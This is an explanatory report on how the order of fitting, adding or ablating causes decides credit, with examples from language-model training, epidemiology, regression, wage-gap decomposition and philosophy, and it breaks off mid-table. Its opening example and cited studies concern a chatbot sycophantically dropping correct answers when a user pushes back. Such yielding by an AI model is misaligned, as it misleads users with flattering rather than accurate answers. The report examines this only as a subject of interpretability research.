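# How the order of fitting or intervention decides which cause gets the credit

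## Two causes, one effect, and how order divides the credit

Credit assignment is the task of working out how much of an effect each of its causes produced. If the causes work separately, an investigator can measure each one and add up the results. If they overlap, or if one depends on another, the answer changes with the order in which the investigator adds them to the analysis or removes them. Economists face this problem when they split a wage gap into its sources, and artificial intelligence researchers face it when they ask which stage of training or which part of a network produced a behaviour.

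Suppose a chatbot answers a quiz question correctly, then drops the answer when the user writes "I think the answer is B". Two teams want to know where this habit came from. The chatbot's developers pretrained it on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of example conversations. The text collection includes forum threads in which people give way to whoever sounds most certain, and the conversations include replies that agree with a mistaken user. One team removes the agreeable replies, retrains the chatbot and finds that it gives way as often as before, so the team concludes that the habit comes from pretraining. The other team removes only the forum threads, retrains, and also sees no change, so it attributes the habit to fine-tuning. Both teams measured correctly, but the threads and the replies were each enough to teach the habit, and each team credited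 the cause it had left in place.

The teams are invented, but their disagreement has a real counterpart. In July 2026, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues) compared models before and after the later training and attributed this habit largely to that training. In October, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin) traced it to machinery that already existed after pretraining. Gupta, Zhang and Jin had all worked on the July paper, so a quarrel between laboratories can't explain the difference.

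### Some terms from machine learning

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. The network has layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. In an image model, early layers might detect edges and deeper ones combine them into faces (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Each layer of a typical language model contains several attention heads, small units that carry information from one position in the text to another. In a toy example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the text contains the phrase "Nobel Peace". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later unit uses both words to predict "Prize".

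Pretraining is by far the largest stage of training. It produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any task. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example inputs paired with desired outputs, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a reward score determines how the weights change. Fine-tuning generally means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Ablation means disabling a component, or skipping a training step, to see what changes.

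### Four measurements and a baseline

For two causes, A and B, the value v(S) is the size of the effect when exactly the causes in the set S are present. This gives four values: v(none), v(A), v(B) and v(AB). In the chatbot case, A could be the forum threads, B the agreeable replies, and v(S) the share of correct answers that the chatbot abandons under pressure.

The investigator also has to choose a baseline, the state that counts as a cause being absent. Deleting all pretraining would leave random weights, which a small set of conversations could hardly turn into a chatbot. A more useful baseline replaces the forum threads with ordinary text.

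For an attention head, the choice is less obvious. An experimenter can replace the head's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network, but they generally prefer a third option, which is to use the head's output on a different prompt. The choice of that prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Suppose the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Substituting activity from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while substituting activity from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language. The same component can get a lot of credit with one of these prompts and none with the other.

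A low value for pretraining alone, measured in chat format, is weak evidence that pretraining contributed little. In the October study, Gupta and colleagues found that four of six base models rarely answered correctly when questions came in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, the base models often abandoned correct answers.

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) uses the same method for bank forecasts. A bank forecasts its credit losses in February and again in May, after the loan portfolio, the economic scenario and perhaps the forecasting model have changed. S is the set of inputs that the analyst has switched to their May versions. Mei and Lin subtract the February forecast from every value, so v(none) is zero. The credits stay the same because they are all differences between values. The number of values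 doubles with each added cause, from four for two causes to 128 for seven, and some combinations may be impossible to run, for example if a new model version cannot read the old data. An experiment that tests every combination has a crossed design. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses one with two pretrained models and two fine-tuning datasets.

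Medicine supplies a complete set of four values. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, take these lung cancer risks from a 1986 study of smoking and asbestos:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smokers** | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| **Smokers** | 0.95% | 4.51% |

First-in credit is what a cause adds when no other listed cause is present. For smoking it is 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83 percentage points. Last-in credit is what a cause adds when all the others are present, and for smoking it is 4.51 − 0.67 = 3.84 points. Smoking's last-in credit is more than four times its first-in credit, even though the smoking itself is the same in both calculations.

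### Why the two orders disagree

The general definitions for two causes are:

- first-in credit of A = v(A) − v(none)
- last-in credit of A = v(AB) − v(B)
- interaction = last-in credit − first-in credit = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

Swapping A and B doesn't change the interaction, so the pair has only one. For smoking and asbestos, it is 4.51 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.12 = 3.01 points.

An analyst who adds the causes one at a time, starting with A, goes from v(none) to v(A) and then to v(AB). A receives its first-in credit, v(A) − v(none), and B receives its last-in credit, v(AB) − v(A). These credits sum to the total effect, v(AB) − v(none), because v(A) cancels. Starting with B gives the same total by way of v(B). Mei and Lin show that the cancellation works for any number of inputs in any order, even though each input's share generally varies with the order. An exact sum is therefore not evidence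 that the split is right.

In the cancer figures, the total to divide is 4.39 points. If smoking comes first, it gets 0.83 points (19%) and asbestos gets 3.56 (81%). If asbestos comes first, smoking gets 3.84 points (87%) and asbestos gets 0.55.

The two orders give different credits because the cause added second gets the whole interaction. B's last-in credit, for example, is its first-in credit plus the interaction. The two orders agree only when the interaction is zero.

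Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, sets out the same algebra for a method that labour economists use to split wage gaps. She illustrates it with a cup of instant coffee, which takes both powder and water. The method credits the pleasure of drinking it to whichever one its position in the order favours, so the credit depends on which goes into the cup first. She also shows that the order can reverse a finding, using data on the share of couples in which both partners have the same level of education. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the effect of changing preferences on that share was negative when counted on its own, but positive when the interaction was also credited to them.

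Many studies don't add the causes in sequence. They measure only the first-in credit of every cause, or only the last-in credit, and neither set has to sum to the total effect. For smoking and asbestos, the first-in credits sum to 1.38 points and the last-in credits to 7.40, while the true total is 4.39. Luo and colleagues point out the same problem in the legal "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a given cause. Two causes can both pass this test, with shares that sum to well over 100%. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) reports the same problem for the separate pathways through which a medical treatment works. The Shapley value, which averages a cause's added effect over every possible order, makes the credits sum to the total, but this doesn't guarantee that each share is correct.

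### Redundancy and complementarity

A negative interaction means the causes are redundant, so either can produce some of the other's effect. If the interaction is positive, they are complementary, and each has a larger effect when the other is present. The arithmetic is clearest in the extreme cases, where every value is 0 or 1.

| | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
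| **Redundant:** either cause suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Complementary:** the effect needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

When A is added first in the redundant case, it produces the entire effect, so B changes nothing and gets no credit. In the complementary case, A produces nothing by itself and the effect appears when B is added, so B gets all the credit.

An analyst who removes causes starts with both present. Removing A first reduces the effect by v(AB) − v(B), which is the last-in credit of A. B is present before and after this removal, so the difference measures what A contributes on top of B. Removing B next reduces the effect by v(B) − v(none), the first-in credit of B. Removing A and then B reverses the steps of adding B and then A, so it gives each cause the same credit.

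| | Adding A, then B | Removing A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| **Redundant** | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| **Complementary** | A gets 0, B gets 1 | A gets 1, B gets 0 |

In these extreme cases, the slogan that the first cause gets the credit holds for only two combinations. When the analyst adds causes, as in fitting, the first gets the credit only if the causes are redundant. When the analyst removes them, as in ablation, the first gets the credit only if they are complementary. In the other two combinations, the last cause added or removed gets the credit.

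The two chatbot teams each removed one cause in a redundant case, so each measured a last-in credit of zero. They then wrongly inferred that the other cause deserved all the credit, which would follow only if the interaction were zero. If each team had instead added one suspicious body of text to a clean chatbot, it would have measured a first-in credit of 1 and could have claimed to have found the whole explanation.

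*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a training stage's effect as the finished model's performance minus the performance of a model whose training skipped only that stage. This last-in credit is useful for estimating what would have happened without the stage, but two fully redundant stages would both score zero.

Training stages can also complement each other. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", so it depends on earlier stages to make good attempts possible. Patel (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, found a milder dependence in a mathematical model of training, where supervised fine-tuning shortened the initial period in which reinforcement learning makes little progress.

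Researchers who study the insides of networks describe the two extremes as logic gates. An OR gate is on when at least one input is on, and an AND gate is on only when both are. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two experiments on such gates. The first adds causes by restoring components in a disrupted network, which tests whether a component is sufficient. The second removes causes by disrupting components in a working network, which tests whether a component is necessary. Restoring one input at a time identifies both inputs of an OR gate but neither input of an AND gate, and disrupting one input at a time does the reverse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same contrast to study how post-training changes a network.

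*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues that most current methods for finding the components behind a behaviour rely on disruption, and so cannot fully recover an OR gate. It also describes an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. The interaction between these inputs is zero, so restoring an input gives it the same credit as disrupting it.

Real effects are usually averages over many people or prompts, and an average can mix the two extremes. Suppose that either body of text is enough to make the chatbot give way on half of a set of prompts, and that the other half takes both. The averages are v(none) = 0, v(A) = v(B) = 0.5 and v(AB) = 1. The interaction is zero and both orders split the credit evenly, even though on each prompt one text gets all the credit and the order determines which.

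The cancer figures also allow a mixture of this kind. Luo and colleagues sort people into types, including those who would develop cancer only with both exposures and those who would develop it with either one alone. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, and nothing else distorts the comparison between the groups, the interaction equals the share of the first type minus the share of the second. The four risks then fit shares of 3.01% and 0%, respectively, and fit shares of 3.56% and 0.55% equally well.

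In statistical fitting, two predictors can also look redundant just because they tend to occur together. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) separates this dependence from actual interaction.

### Three meanings of "order"

Analysis order is the order in which an investigator fits, adds or removes causes. It is a choice about the calculation and doesn't change what is being studied. For example, smokers who worked with asbestos had a 4.51% risk of lung cancer whichever exposure an epidemiologist subtracts first.

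Causes also act in an order of their own. For a language model, this is the training order, the order of its data or stages. Some rules assign credit by when each cause acted. Online advertisers commonly credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked, even though, as Luo and colleagues note, earlier display advertisements make people respond more strongly to later search advertisements. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), a work of formal logic, defines the primary cause as the action that contributes directly to the effect, after which the effect is achieved and persists. For the zeros and ones above, this definition picks the earlier cause under redundancy and the later one under complementarity. These are the same causes that get the credit when an analyst adds them in the order they happened.

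A researcher who compares a base model with its fine-tuned version may be adding causes in the order of training without noticing. The difference between the two models is the last-in credit of fine-tuning, and whatever the base model already did is credited to pretraining. This comparison is convenient because both models already exist, but that doesn't make its split of the credit the right one. The researcher could also ask what the same fine-tuning would have done to a model with different pretraining, and the answer would differ if the stages interact.

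The order in which causes act can change the effect itself. A vaccine given a month before an infection does something that it cannot do a month after. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) treats the sequence of post-training stages as a design decision, to be judged by whether it suits the model's current bottleneck. When sequence matters, v(AB) has one value for A followed by B and another for B followed by A, so the four measurements become five and the algebra above applies to each sequence separately. Changing the training order can therefore change the total, which can be checked only by training the model both ways, whereas changing the order of analysis on one finished model can change only how the total is divided.

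## Statistical fitting when the causes are correlated

The chatbot teams could remove each body of text separately, but many investigators can only observe causes as they occur, and causes often occur together. Students who attend more classes, for example, also tend to study more at home. Few students do a lot of one and little of the other, so if both habits raise exam marks, the data contain little evidence for separating their effects.

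### Why the first predictor gets the shared part

Regression predicts an outcome, here the exam mark, from one or more predictors. It multiplies each predictor by a coefficient and adds up the results. It chooses the coefficients that make the total squared prediction error as small as possible. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. It is 0 if they do no better than guessing the average mark for everyone and 1 if they are exact. R² can therefore serve as the value v(S), where S is the set of predictors in the regression and v(none) is zero.

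With two predictors, R² depends on three correlations, which measure on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If r1 and r2 are the correlations of the predictors with the outcome, and r12 is their correlation with each other, then

R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

With only the first predictor, R² is simply r1².

Suppose attendance and study time each have a correlation of 0.6 with exam marks and 0.8 with each other. Together they give R² = (0.36 + 0.36 − 0.576) / 0.36 = 0.40. Attendance alone gives 0.36, so an analyst who enters it first credits it with 0.36 and study time with the remaining 0.04. Entering study time first swaps these figures, so whichever predictor is entered first looks nine times as important as the other.

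Only 0.04 of the total is unique to each predictor. The remaining 0.32 is shared variance, which either predictor can account for without the other, so it goes to whichever one the analyst enters first. Rearranging the formula gives the credit of the second predictor directly:

credit of predictor 2, entered second = (r2 − r1·r12)² / (1 − r12²)

The product r1·r12, here 0.48, is the correlation that study time would have with marks if it provided no information beyond what attendance provides. The actual correlation is 0.6, only slightly higher, so study time adds little.

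The regression behind these numbers is purely additive, even though the interaction in R², by the definition used for smoking and asbestos, is 0.04 − 0.36 = −0.32, which looks like redundancy. With everything measured in standard deviations, the predicted mark is one third of attendance plus one third of study time, so an extra unit of attendance raises the prediction by the same amount however much a student studies. When attendance is the only predictor, its coefficient rises to 0.6 because students who attend more also tend to study more, and the coefficient now includes part of the contribution of study time (1/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.6).

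*Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) demonstrates the same transfer by subtracting from the second predictor everything it has in common with the first. The first predictor's coefficient goes up but R² does not change, so the regression predicts as well as before and only the division of credit is different.

*How statistical model development can obscure inequities in STEM student outcomes* (2021) warns that researchers can make a predictor look more or less worth keeping by changing when they add it to the model. It advises against using explained variance to choose models in studies of equity in science education.

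### Suppression

Correlation between predictors can also favour the one that enters last. In 1941 the psychologist Paul Horst noticed that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve a prediction, as *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) recounts. He called such a variable a suppressor.

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a timed written test to predict how well applicants will do a job. The score depends partly on knowledge of the job and partly on reading speed, which is of no use in the job. The test score has a correlation of 0.6 with job performance. Reading speed has a correlation of 0.6 with the test score and 0 with performance. The formula gives R² = 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.5625.

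| | Credit of test score | Credit of reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Test score entered first** | 0.36 | 0.2025 |
| **Reading speed entered first** | 0.5625 | 0 |

Reading speed does not predict performance by itself. But when it is added to the test score, the regression can subtract the points that fast readers gained just by reading fast. The adjusted score is a cleaner measure of job knowledge and has a correlation of 0.75 with performance, which gives an R² of 0.5625. The interaction in R² is now +0.2025, so the two predictors look complementary.

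The regression makes this deduction by giving reading speed a negative coefficient of about −0.56. Someone who took that coefficient for a causal effect would conclude that fast readers do the job worse, which is false in this example. *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) lists several warning signs of suppression, two of which appear here: R² is larger than the sum of the squared correlations, and a predictor with no correlation with the outcome has a large coefficient.

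### Three kinds of sums of squares

Statistical software usually reports these credits as sums of squares. A predictor's sum of squares is the amount by which it reduces the total squared prediction error, and dividing it by the outcome's total sum of squares gives its share of R². There are several versions, which differ in what else is in the model when the software measures a term's contribution. Their numbered names come from the statistics program SAS, according to TIBCO's *Sums of Squares*.

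| | Other terms in the model when a term's contribution is measured |
|---|---|
| **Type I (sequential)** | Only the terms entered before it |
| **Type II** | All other terms, except interactions that contain it |
| **Type III** | All other terms, including interactions that contain it |

An interaction term is an extra predictor that lets the effect of one factor depend on the level of another. In a regression without interaction terms, Types II and III are the same, and both give each predictor its last-in credit.

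BYU-Idaho's *Analysis of Unbalanced Data* explains Type I sums of squares with an experiment on plant height. One factor is thinning, the removal of neighbouring plants that compete for light and nutrients, and the other is whether the plant was small or large at the start. In a simpler version with invented numbers, a small, unthinned plant grows to 20 cm, and thinning and a large start each add 10 cm. Of ten plants, four started large and were thinned, four started small and were not thinned, one started large and was not thinned, and one started small and was thinned. The total sum of squares is 800. If thinning is fitted first, it gets 640 and initial size gets 160. If initial size is fitted first, it gets 640 and thinning gets 160.

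Type II and Type III sums of squares give 160 to each factor, regardless of order. These credits sum to only 320, because the factors share the other 480 and a rule that enters every term last gives it to neither. With suppression, the same rule gives credits that sum to more than R². Test score gets 0.5625 and reading speed gets 0.2025, a total of 0.765, but R² is 0.5625. The gain of 0.2025 requires both predictors, so the rule counts it twice.

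*Revisiting the Conceptualization of Multiple Linear Regression* (2023) finds what may be the first recognisable Type III calculation in a 1951 paper by Woolf, who changed the order of the predictors and was surprised that the parts no longer added up. It also states that sequential and last-in credits can have the same total only if the predictors are uncorrelated. That is almost always true, but there are exceptions. For example, if two predictors have correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 with the outcome and 0.8 with each other, R² is 0.45. The predictor with the 0.6 correlation gets 0.36 and the other gets 0.09, whichever is fitted first, because the overlap and the suppression cancel exactly. Agreement between the two orders is therefore weak evidence that the predictors are uncorrelated.

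Statisticians have argued for decades about which type to use. *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data* (Smith and Cribbie, 2014) recommends Type II for main effects, the effects of single factors. Type III measures the effect of thinning as the simple average of its effects on small and large plants, however many there are of each. That average can be hard to interpret if thinning helps one group and harms the other. According to *A3. ANOVA Types (I, II, III)*, the standard `anova()` function in the programming language R always computes Type I. With unbalanced data, two people who type the same factors in a different order will therefore get different tables.

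### Gelbach's decomposition of a wage gap

Economists meet this problem when they try to explain a difference in pay between two groups. They start with the raw gap and add characteristics such as education and experience one at a time, crediting each change in the estimated gap to the characteristic just added. *When Do Covariates Matter?* (Gelbach, 2016) shows that this credit depends on the order of addition whenever the added characteristics are correlated with each other, and illustrates this with the Black–white wage gap in a long-running American survey of young people.

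In *Understanding the Racial Gaps in the Early Career Experiences of Millennial Men*, a more recent study using data from the same survey programme, Sai Luo finds that childhood neighbourhood explains a meaningful share of the Black–white gaps in employment and earnings when considered alone. Neighbourhood adds little or nothing once family background and individual skills are included.

*How much do Covariates Matter?*, a tutorial for the statistics package PyFixest, applies Gelbach's method to a gender wage gap, using 4,165 American observations from 1976 to 1982. The raw gap is 0.474 on a logarithmic scale, so men typically earned about 61% more than women. Adding six characteristics to the regression reduces the gap to 0.410, so together they account for 0.064. The tutorial adds the characteristics in two sequences that differ only in whether ethnicity comes last or first.

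| Part of the gap credited to | Ethnicity last | Ethnicity first | Gelbach's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.000 | −0.014 | 0.001 |
| Experience | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Occupation | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Industry | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Year | −0.004 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Ethnicity | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| **Total (before rounding)** | **0.064** | **0.064** | **0.064** |

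Ethnicity accounts for 59% of the explained part of the gap if it is added first and 34% if it is added last. Education's contribution also depends on the order. Education explains none of the gap when it is added first, because men and women in the sample had almost the same average schooling. But among workers of the same ethnicity, the men had slightly less schooling than the women, so adding education after ethnicity makes the unexplained gap larger.

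Gelbach's method uses the omitted-variable formula, which relates two regressions. The short regression predicts wages from gender alone, and the long one adds all the characteristics. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out the formula, which Sir David Cox called Cochran's formula. For a wage gap, it is:

gap in the short regression = gap in the long regression + the sum, over all characteristics, of (average difference between men and women × coefficient in the long regression)

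Each product in the sum is the credit given to one characteristic. For ethnicity, the share of workers who were not African-American was about 17 percentage points higher among the men, and being in that group has a coefficient of 0.133 in the long regression. The credit is 0.17 × 0.133, or about 0.023. When ethnicity enters first, its coefficient is 0.227, because it also picks up differences in education, occupation and other characteristics that the regression doesn't yet include. Multiplying the same 17 points by 0.227 gives the larger credit in the table, apart from rounding.

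The order of fitting no longer matters because every coefficient comes from the same long regression. Experience gets 0.039, less than in either of the other columns, so the result is not a compromise between the sequences. The credits also depend on which characteristics the long regression includes. The same dataset records marital status and union membership, and adding these could change every credit.

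Another choice remains if a characteristic's coefficient differs between the two groups. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a special case of Gelbach's method, is a standard way to split a gap into a part that characteristics explain and a part that they don't. Analysts typically fit a separate regression for each group, then must decide whose coefficients to use. Suppose men earn $3 an hour more than women and have four more years of experience, and that each year is worth $1 an hour to men and 50 cents to women. At the men's rate, experience explains $4, more than the whole gap, and the unexplained part is −$1. At the women's rate, it explains $2, and the unexplained part is +$1. Many readers take the unexplained part as a sign of discrimination, and here its direction depends on which group's rate the analyst uses. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) studies such reversals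 and shows how variables missing from the data can produce them.

### What the data cannot say about causes

None of these calculations can establish which predictor causes which. The three correlations in the exam example are consistent with several causal explanations. If attending classes leads students to study more, and nothing else links the three quantities, putting attendance first makes sense, because its 0.36 includes its effect through study time. If studying leads students to attend, the reverse order is right. If a third factor, such as conscientiousness, drives both habits but affects marks only through them, the 0.36 that either habit gets when entered first is too high, because part of it belongs to the other habit.

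The same ambiguity affects the finding on childhood neighbourhoods. If growing up in a poor neighbourhood reduces the skills that employers pay for, a regression that already includes skills leaves out the part of the neighbourhood's effect that works through them. The neighbourhood can therefore have a large effect even if it gets little credit when added last. Huber (2015) shows in *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* that conventional decompositions in effect assume a causal model that is probably too simple.

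Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, work out when the parts of a sequential decomposition have a causal meaning. Their basic rule is to put causes before their effects and then check each variable's part separately. The variables already in the model must remove any misleading association between the new variable and the outcome, such as one due to a common cause. If the decomposition includes every relevant variable, an order that puts causes first always passes this check.

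Their main example is the quality of hospital care. A patient's social group can affect their medical condition, both can affect which hospital they go to, and all three can affect how quickly they receive treatment. An analyst who enters social group first measures all of its influence, including its effect through the patient's condition. One who enters medical condition first asks whether groups with the same medical needs receive different care, which may be the better question for a study of unfair treatment. The two orders measure different things, so their results can differ without contradiction. If an unmeasured factor affects both the patient's condition and the quality of care, the part credited to condition can no longer be interpreted causally, but the part credited to the hospital may still be.

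Causal order does not rank causes that act side by side. Saarela and Karvanen prefer to treat such causes as a single block with one joint credit, whereas other researchers average over the possible orders. In the third version of the exam example, the block of attendance and study time would get a joint credit of 0.40.

### Correlation and interaction are different problems

The ten plants showed that credit can depend on the order even when each cause has the same effect regardless of the other. The order mattered because so many of the plants were both large and thinned, which made the two factors correlated. If the gardener instead grows two plants of each of the four kinds, the factors are uncorrelated. The total sum of squares is then 400, and thinning and size get 200 each in either order. Random assignment roughly removes the correlation in larger experiments, although chance can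 leave some imbalance, and the correlation can return if plants of one kind die more often.

The smoking and asbestos example shows the other problem, interaction. Each of the four cancer risks is an average within one group, so changing how many smokers worked with asbestos would not remove the interaction. The same applies to training experiments with a crossed design.

A balanced experiment can make an interaction easy to overlook. Suppose that only large, thinned plants reach 40 cm and all the others stop at 20 cm. With two plants of each kind, the analysis assigns a sum of squares of 200 each to thinning, size and their interaction, whatever the order of fitting, even though thinning adds 20 cm to a large plant and nothing to a small one. Now suppose that every plant reaches 40 cm unless it is both small and unthinned. The causes are now redundant rather than complementary, but the three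 sums of squares are still 200 each. A reader needs the average height of each of the four kinds of plant to tell the two cases apart.

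## Whether interacting causes have a correct share of the credit

A balanced experiment removes the correlation between two causes but not any interaction between them. Smoking and asbestos together raise lung cancer risk by 3.01 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects, and studying more workers will not show which cause this extra risk belongs to. It may belong to neither, in which case there is no correct way to divide it between them.

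### Three demands on a share

Someone who asks how much of an effect each cause produced usually expects three things of the answer:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the whole effect.
- Order-independence: the shares stay the same whichever cause the analyst takes first.
- A definite background: each share is the difference its cause makes in one specified situation, with every other cause either present or absent.

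If there are two causes and each one's share must be measured against a definite background, A's share is either its first-in credit, measured with B absent, or its last-in credit, measured with B present. B's share is likewise either its first-in or its last-in credit, so there are four possible pairs of shares.

| Share of A | Share of B | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| First-in | First-in | Whole effect minus the interaction |
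| Last-in | Last-in | Whole effect plus the interaction |
| First-in | Last-in | Whole effect |
| Last-in | First-in | Whole effect |

If the interaction is zero, all four rows are identical and the shares meet every demand. If it isn't zero, no pair of shares meets all three demands. Completeness rules out the top two rows. The bottom two are the sequential credits for adding A first and for adding B first, so picking one of them means picking an order.

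An analyst could use the measurements to choose the order, for instance by always starting with the cause that has the larger first-in credit. This rule doesn't settle the order when two causes are interchangeable, as the forum threads and the agreeable replies were. It can also produce strange results. Smoking has a larger first-in credit than asbestos (0.83 points against 0.55), so it would go first and get only 19% of the total.

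Each of the usual methods gives up one demand, as the cancer figures show.

| | Smoking | Asbestos | Sum | Demand given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential, smoking first** | 0.83 | 3.56 | 4.39 | Order-independence |
| **Last-in** | 3.84 | 3.56 | 7.40 | Completeness |
| **Shapley value** | 2.335 | 2.055 | 4.39 | A definite background |

The Shapley value for smoking is halfway between its first-in and last-in credit, so it doesn't match the effect of smoking in either asbestos workers or other people.

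Credit is hard to divide between interacting causes even when no data are missing. Suppose a rectangle grows from 2 cm wide and 3 cm high to 4 cm wide and 5 cm high, so its area increases from 6 to 20 cm². Widening alone would add a 6 cm² strip at the side, and extra height alone would add a 4 cm² strip on top. The last 4 cm² is a square in the corner that appears only if both dimensions grow, so we can't say how much of the new area is due to width. Sequential credit gives the corner to whichever dimension the analyst changes second, last-in credit counts it twice, and the Shapley value splits it equally between the two.

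If the baseline width and height are both zero, the corner is the whole rectangle. Returning either dimension to zero then removes the entire area, and neither dimension produces any area by itself.

### Two guns and one death

In overdetermination, two causes both operate and either would have been enough. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and each bullet is fatal, the last-in credit of each shot is zero, which suggests that nobody killed the victim. The first-in credit of each shot is the whole death. The Shapley value gives each shot half. Those halves sum to one death, although adding a shot never produces half a death.

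Completeness matters more in some settings than in others. A court that divides a single sum of damages between two defendants needs shares that total 100%, but a coroner who asks whether each shot was fatal can answer yes twice. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines the several meanings of "a more important cause" when courts apportion legal responsibility.

Preemption is a different case, in which one cause acts and thereby keeps a backup from acting. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober's *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have done it if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot seems both to be a very important cause of the death and to make no difference to whether Moriarty dies.

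Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, traces the two intuitions to two comparisons. If Moriarty's death is scored as 1 and his survival as 0, Holmes's shot has a strength of 1 − 0 = 1 compared with a situation in which neither man fires, and 1 − 1 = 0 compared with one in which Watson fires instead. Northcott concedes that the first comparison holds Watson's inaction fixed, which is unusual in the philosophical literature. On the philosopher David Lewis's influential account, Watson would normally fire if Holmes didn't, so Lewis had to define causation carefully to count Holmes's shot as a cause at all.

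If the two causes are "Holmes is armed and willing" and "Watson is armed and willing", the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, exactly as in overdetermination. Any formula that uses only these values must therefore give the same credit whether the death came from two bullets or one. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about what happened in between, such as which gun was fired. If the causes are instead the shots that actually occurred, Holmes's is the only one and gets the full credit of 1, so the analyst's description of the causes can determine the answer.

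### Gravity, corn and the choice of comparison

Sober also compared physics with biology. When gravity and electricity both act on a particle, their accelerations add, so gravity contributes the same amount whether or not the electrical force is present. The physicist's shares meet all three demands. Genes and environment don't combine this way, since a plant with no genes and a plant with no environment would both have a height of zero. Biologists therefore usually ask how much of the variation in a population each factor accounts for, using the sums of squares described above. Sober concluded that scientists have no single way of apportioning causal responsibility.

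Northcott rejects that conclusion. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as

strength = E(C1 and W) − E(C0 and W)

where E is the level of the effect, C1 is the actual state of the cause, C0 is the state to compare it with, and W stands for the background conditions. The formula covers both sciences. In physics, people tend to agree that C0 is the absence of the force, so the choice goes unnoticed.

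His 2006 paper applies the same idea to a table of invented heights for corn plants.

| | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expensive seed** | 145 cm | 115 cm | 85 cm |
| **Normal seed** | 140 cm | 110 cm | 80 cm |
| **Cheap seed** | 135 cm | 105 cm | 75 cm |

The genes of the plant that reached 145 cm made a difference of 145 cm compared with no genes at all. Its environment also made a difference of 145 cm compared with one in which nothing grows, such as interstellar space. But the expensive seed added only 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two seeds, and SuperGro added 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertilisers. All four figures are correct, each for a different comparison.

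The two differences of 145 cm add up to 290 cm, though the plant is only 145 cm tall. Northcott sees no paradox, because genes and environment together also have a strength of 145 cm and no cause gets more than the whole. In this report's terms, he gives up completeness in exchange for a definite background. He shows that Sober's two sciences can share one meaning of causal strength, but he agrees that a cause has no single strength until someone specifies both the comparison and the background.

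The comparison matters even when the causes do not interact. In the corn table, each fertiliser makes the same difference whichever seed the farmer plants, and the analysis of variance gives fertiliser a sum of squares of 5,400 and seed only 150. Suppose the farmer uses each seed and each fertiliser on a third of her field and can afford one of two changes. She can plant expensive seed everywhere, which raises the average height by 5 cm, or increase SuperGro's share of the field from a third to 40%, which raises it by 3 cm. She should buy the seed, although fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much of the variation. If the two options were different, fertiliser could be the better purchase.

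### Lewontin on shares of variance

The geneticist Richard Lewontin had already argued against using variance shares to guide intervention. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974), he considers two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one lays bricks while the other prepares the mortar, it would be absurd to measure who did more by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. Likewise, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes.

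Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by dividing up the variation in height across a population, which does have a numerical answer. Lewontin objects that the answer describes only that population in the conditions it happens to live in. The useful object, he argues, is the norm of reaction, a table or curve that shows what each genotype produces in each environment. Here is one with invented plant heights:

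| | Cool | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Genotype 1** | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| **Genotype 2** | 10 cm | 40 cm |

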